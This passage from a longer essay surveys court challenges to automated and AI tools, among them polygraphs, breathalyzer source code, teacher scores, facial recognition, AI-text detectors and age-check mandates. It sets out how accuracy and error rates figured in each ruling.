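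Platforms need another approved product to move to, so regulators should approve several and require contracts that let customers leave with their records. Having several testers also helps, but only if the regulator assigns them. The bond market had three major rating agencies, and issuers used the competition between them to get higher ratings.

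## Challenging a tool or its mandate in court

A judge may be the first outsider to examine how well a tool works if it has never been independently tested. People have gone to court to keep a tool's result out of evidence, to see a vendor's secret method, to show that a public body never checked the tool it bought, and to strike down the rule that requires the tool. How closely judges examined accuracy depended mostly on the type of challenge.

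### Excluding a result as evidence

American law on machine evidence began with a forerunner of the polygraph. At James Frye's murder trial in Washington, his lawyers offered testimony from a scientist who had measured Frye's blood pressure during questioning. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court excluded the test because it had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field, without asking how often the test was wrong.

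The Supreme Court replaced that standard for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a drug blamed for birth defects. Some states still use the older one. Under *Daubert*, a judge deciding whether to admit scientific evidence can consider:

- whether anybody can test the method, and has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
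- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the field generally accepts it

This made the error rate a legal consideration, but the court set no maximum, and a judge can admit a method that does badly on one of the five questions. For an AI tool, the third and fourth questions are probably the hardest to answer. A vendor may have an error rate for one threshold while its customer uses another, and there may be no standard for choosing between them.

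In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman faced a court-martial after a urine test found methamphetamine. An Air Force polygraph had indicated no deception when he denied using drugs, but military rules ban all polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas cited accuracy estimates ranging from 87% to little better than a coin toss, and concluded that there was no scientific consensus. Four of the justices who voted with him pointed out that the government relied heavily on polygraphs for security decisions while arguing in court that they were unreliable.

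In both polygraph cases, the accused wanted the result admitted. A strict rule on unproven tools therefore doesn't always help the weaker party. A student who offers a detector's "human-written" result as proof of honesty should expect the same objections as a university that offers a flag as proof of cheating.

### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

Courts now apply *Daubert* through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert witnesses. If an expert relies on software, the judge can examine the software too. The rule doesn't clearly apply when somebody offers the software's output without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

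The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707 (unrelated to the military's polygraph ban, also numbered 707). The first version, published for comment in August 2025, applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. According to Law360, it exempted "basic scientific instruments". Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to leave out the expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit such evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

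The revised draft of May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. The side offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The other side would get advance notice. In the explanatory note, the committee expects judges to look at:

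- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anybody has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works

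A vendor that tested its own product and published one average would do badly on nearly all of these. The note gives less guidance on how good a tool has to be, since it doesn't define a "low" error rate. The draft also drops the exemption for scientific instruments. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives, which is so broad that lawyers could argue over whether a breathalyzer counts.

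None of this is law. Furman's committee decided in May not to move the rule forward, and the law firm Proskauer reports that the committee above it agreed in June. A small conference with technical experts was set for 15 October (LexVisio, 2026). It was to consider whether the rule is needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a letter from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence lawyers. Bloomberg Law calculated in May that even if the committee revives the rule, no version could take effect for more than three years (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

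The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that prosecutors and others already use AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Those who want to wait say there is no problem to solve yet. The two groups have the better argument, at least for the notice requirement. A defendant who doesn't know that a program produced the evidence can't object to it, so the lack of reported disputes is weak evidence that there is no problem.

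The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who says a video is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and the other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. If the only evidence of fakery is a detector's score, the judge will have to decide how much weight to give it. Deepfake issues are still rare in court, and in a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported having dealt with one.

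### Getting past a trade secret

An error rate measures how often a tool fails, but an outsider may need to see the program to find out why. In *State v. Chun* (2008), twenty people charged with drink-driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, whose maker, Draeger, at first resisted handing over its source code. The state's highest court had a retired judge hold months of hearings, and both Draeger and the defendants eventually had outside firms review the code.

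Base One Technologies, the defendants' reviewer, found software that it said would not pass industry standards. One complaint was about averaging. The program averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third reading, and so on:

*A*ₙ = (*A*ₙ₋₁ + *r*ₙ) / 2

Here *r*ₙ is the latest reading and *A*ₙ is the running average. After four readings, the last counts for half the average and the first for only an eighth. This uneven weighting makes almost no difference if the readings are steady, so an apparent mistake in the code doesn't necessarily make the result wrong. The reviews also found a bug that could produce a wrong final result when a driver had to give a third breath sample.

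The court rejected the drivers' main argument and found the Alcotest reliable enough to use, subject to conditions. Among other things, the state had to have the bug fixed, recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, lower the volume of breath required from women over 60, keep a central database of results, and give each defendant the calibration records. The record-keeping proved useful later, because the missing thermometer readings in *Cassidy* mattered only in a state whose courts expected proof of every step. But in 2013 the court excused the state from making the software changes, because it expected the machines to go out of service within a few years.

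Teachers in Houston won a ruling over a scoring tool without anyone fully examining its code. The school district used a score called EVAAS, which the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, the district did not check the scores, and correcting one teacher's score could mean recalculating everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct.

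The teachers' argument about secrecy survived. The judge said that if the district wanted to dismiss teachers using a score they couldn't check, the remedy was to stop the policy, not to make SAS reveal its trade secret. The judge rejected the teachers' other argument, that the score was so inaccurate that using it was irrational, a claim that must meet a very high legal bar. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and to pay $237,000 towards legal fees.

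That reasoning depends on the US Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, which binds public bodies and protects things like a public job. It would apply much better to a state university that expels students over a secret detector score than to a private platform that closes an account.

European data protection law also applies to private companies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but saying how the result would have changed if some of the data had been different may help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection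 authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

A user wrongly blocked by a face scan could try the same argument. But the right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and a platform would probably argue that losing an account doesn't qualify. The ruling also concerns explanations, not error rates, so an applicant could learn that a recent change of address lowered their score without learning how often the score is wrong.

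### Public bodies that took the vendor's word

South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued with support from the campaign group Liberty. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled the practice unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

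The court also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never established, either itself or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. A witness for the vendor gave an assurance about the training photographs, but the details were commercially confidential. The judges thought the vendor's reluctance to disclose them might be understandable, but the force could not pass its duty on to a supplier.

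There was no evidence that the software was biased, but Bridges only had to show that the police had not checked whether it was. A claimant can show this with the other side's own documents. Bridges lost on a broader argument, that the intrusion into his rights was out of proportion to the benefits.

The *Bridges* ruling led the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software for the South Wales and London forces. It reported in 2023 that, at a threshold of 0.6, there was no statistically significant difference in false alarms between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The police went back to using the cameras, but anyone supervising them can use this finding, because an inspector can check which threshold the police have set.

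Of these cases, *Bridges* applies most directly to AI tools in Britain. Universities there, unlike private platforms, also have the equality duty, so a university that buys an AI-text detector should probably ask for its false-alarm rates by group before using it on students.

### Students accused by a detector

Courts have only begun to hear students' challenges, and the early rulings depend heavily on what other evidence the school had. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), parents in Massachusetts sued after a high school punished their child for using AI in a history project. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, had flagged the text. But the teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates, and the project cited books that didn't exist. A federal judge refused to order the school to change the grade or clear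 the record while the case continued. The ruling is of very little help in judging Turnitin's accuracy, because the school could have made its case without the tool.

A New York judge reached the opposite result in a later case against Adelphi University, where the finding relied much more on Turnitin's score. The judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. Both rulings came from trial courts, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a careful school would expect a finding to be harder to defend when it relies more on a tool's score.

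How much weight could a flag carry by itself? In a civil case, the usual standard is "more likely than not". With *b* again as the base rate (here, the share of comparable essays that break the rule), *s* as the catch rate and *f* as the false-alarm rate, a flag is more likely right than wrong when

*b* × *s* > (1 − *b*) × *f*, which means *b* > *f* / (*s* + *f*)

If a detector has a catch rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flag meets the civil standard of proof when the base rate is above about 1%. This is uncomfortable for students, because a detector that good could meet the standard in most classes without any other evidence. A university that wanted to be 95% sure would need a base rate of at least 16%.

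The calculation changes substantially if the rule allows light AI editing, which detectors often flag. If all honest students edit that way and the detector flags 40% of them, more than 29% of students must have broken the rule before a flag is more likely to be right than wrong. An accused student's best argument is therefore often about what the detector classifies as AI-written.

### Attacking the mandate

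People who challenge the rule itself ask a court to protect everyone it affects at once. In the leading cases, judges mostly treated the tool's errors as something the law could tolerate.

*United States v. American Library Association* (2003) concerned a law that withheld federal internet subsidies from public libraries unless they filtered out pornography. The trial court had studied the filters closely and found that they wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of web pages. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's main answer to the wrongful blocking was that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that a library that couldn't do this promptly might face a separate challenge.

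The error rate therefore mattered less than how quickly somebody could correct an error. This is a sensible way to judge false alarms if the correction is quick, but it doesn't help with misses, or with people who are too embarrassed to ask for a correction.

Poland challenged a copyright law at the EU's Court of Justice because, in practice, the law makes large platforms filter uploads. Software can recognise a song but can't easily tell a pirated copy from a legal parody. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court dismissed the challenge, but only because it read the law as containing safeguards. It said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression, and that platforms must give users a quick way to complain.

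Poland lost the case, but the court set something close to an accuracy standard, without giving a numerical threshold. The standard could matter again if the EU requires scanning for abuse material, because a classifier that raises three false alarms for every correct flag would be hard to defend under it.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a trade association for the adult industry challenged a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority held that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so Texas just had to show that it served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The majority compared the checks to showing identification when buying alcohol. Gizmodo noted that at the hearing the justices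 did not discuss in depth how well the various age-check technologies work.

That omission matters less for Texas than it would elsewhere. The Texas law relies on government identification and transactional data rather than on estimating age from a face, although the state's lawyer told the court that sites could use facial recognition. Governments may cite *Paxton* in support of face scans, but nobody in that case had to defend the scans' error rates.

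ThePrint reported that the challengers also argued that content-filtering software would protect children better. Twenty-two years earlier, opponents of the library law had attacked filters for blocking too much. The arguments are compatible, since a parent can choose a filter for one child's phone, but they show how easily people can overlook a tool's faults when they propose it as an alternative.

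### The Australian hearing

Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but the High Court has found in it an implied freedom of political communication. A law that burdens this freedom must pursue a legitimate purpose in a proportionate way. The judges usually ask whether the law is rationally connected to its purpose, whether an obvious and equally practical alternative would restrict the freedom less, and whether the law's benefit is adequate given the burden.

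*Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the government accepts that the under-16 rule limits how young people take part in political debate online but calls it proportionate. An order reproduced in the High Court of Australia's *Reddit, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Australia & Anor* (2026) sent the case to the full court as a "special case", in which the parties agree on the facts and the legal questions beforehand. This saves time, but it also means that nobody cross-examines the companies that sell the age checks.

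Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, called Australia's social media ban "inept", partly because the law doesn't name any specific measure for keeping children out. AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reports that he also argued that the government should regulate harmful features directly, and that the law leaves out gaming sites where children also face bullying. Joanna Davidson, representing the government, listed seven risks to children, from poor sleep to suicidal thoughts, according to Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026).

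On the second day, Stephen Lloyd, also for the government, said it was unclear whether children were keeping accounts because the age checks were weak or because platforms had failed to use them, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026). Lloyd said the law would help to protect children in either case. So after eleven months, the government did not claim to know how well the tools worked. eSafety's own survey of parents suggests the main reason was that platforms had failed to use the checks.

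In this test, each child the tool misses helps both sides. The miss makes the law less useful, which helps Reddit, but the child can still post, which reduces the burden on speech. False alarms help only the challengers, because they silence people the law was never meant to affect. A law that misses many children can still be rationally connected to protecting them, so the first question is easy for the government. Accuracy matters more when the judges weigh the law's benefit against its burden.

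The judges had not ruled by the start of December, and Newsday expected them to take months. *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, suggests that if the judges find the law proportionate, the "social experiment" would continue while the regulator and the platforms look for better methods. A government win wouldn't settle whether any platform's checks were good enough. The enforcement case that eSafety is preparing should address that question by putting each company's retry limits and thresholds before a judge.

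### Whether narrow challenges do better

| Case | What the court asked about accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye* (1923) | Only whether experts accepted the method | Test excluded |
| *Scheffer* (1998) | Reviewed conflicting estimates | Ban on polygraph evidence upheld |
| *Chun* (2008) | A great deal, including the source code | Breathalyzer accepted with conditions |
| Houston teachers (2017) | Whether teachers could check their scores | Claim allowed to proceed, then settled |
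| *Bridges* (2020) | Whether the police had checked for bias | Use of the cameras ruled unlawful |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) | Whether the person could understand the result | Right to an explanation |
| *American Library Association* (2003) | Considered false alarms, but relied on easy unblocking | Law upheld |
| *Poland* (2022) | Required filters to tell lawful from unlawful content | Law upheld, with safeguards |
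| *Paxton* (2025) | Very little | Law upheld |
| Australia (2026) | Cause of the misses left unclear | No ruling yet |

People who contested a particular result or use of a tool have done better than those who challenged a mandate. They won something substantial in Houston, Austria, South Wales, the Adelphi case, *Cassidy* and *Hallinan*, but lost in *Harris* and lost most of *Chun*. This count leaves out the two polygraph cases, where the accused wanted the result admitted. The three completed challenges to a mandate in the table all failed. X, the social media company, also lost a challenge to Ireland's online safety code and then set out age checks that include facial age estimation, according to Biometric Update.

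These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and there is a large exception. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said in July 2025 that courts had blocked social media laws concerning minors in at least ten US states, including California, Texas and Florida. Some of those wins didn't last. Biometric Update reported that NetChoice had just lost its injunction in Mississippi. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Has Edge in Argument to Enforce Social Media Age Rules*, an appeals judge in the Florida case asked how a court could strike down a whole law without knowing all the ways it might apply.

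NetChoice mainly argued that the laws burden lawful speech, an objection that would apply even to a perfect age check. So courts can block mandates, but the tool's error rate wasn't why they blocked these. An opponent who has only evidence of inaccuracy will probably achieve more by challenging a particular use of the tool than by challenging the mandate.

The winners of the narrower cases showed that the people relying on the tool couldn't demonstrate that it was right. Hardly any of them had to prove that it was wrong about them. Cassidy didn't show that the breath reading was false, Bridges didn't show bias, and the Houston teachers didn't recalculate their scores. The drivers in *Chun* tried to show that the machine itself was unreliable, which is harder, and mostly failed. A lawyer with a limited budget should ask for the validation records before hiring someone to read the code.

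A narrow win brings only a limited remedy. The Houston settlement bound one school district, and the Austrian customer won an explanation but not a phone contract.

### Who can afford to sue

Almost none of the challengers in these cases paid their legal costs alone. Bridges had Liberty's support, the Houston teachers had their union's, and the New Jersey and Massachusetts drivers pooled their challenges. The challengers to whole mandates were a library association, a national government, a trade association and companies such as Reddit and X.

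In Australia, two 15-year-olds without that backing were among the original plaintiffs in a case brought by the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. They left over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if the challenge failed, ABC News reported. One has since turned 16, so the rule no longer applies to him. After they left, the group had to argue that it was entitled to sue because it has members under 16 and exists to defend young people's rights online. Its standing is one of the questions listed in the High Court of Australia's *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*.

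A lawsuit over one wrongly blocked account or one failed essay will usually cost far more than the harm. In some places, complaining to a regulator is a cheaper option. The Austrian customer began by complaining to the data protection authority, which is free in the EU. In the United States, a complaint to the FTC can lead to an order like the one against Workado, though it won't restore anyone's grade.

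A rule can reduce the cost of a challenge more than any court can. New Jersey prosecutors must give every driver the machine's calibration records without asking for a reason. An equivalent rule for AI tools would require disclosure of the tool's version, its threshold, the person's score and the latest independent error rates with each contested decision. With this information, a student or a 17-year-old could make the main arguments in this section to an appeals panel without a lawyer or an expert.
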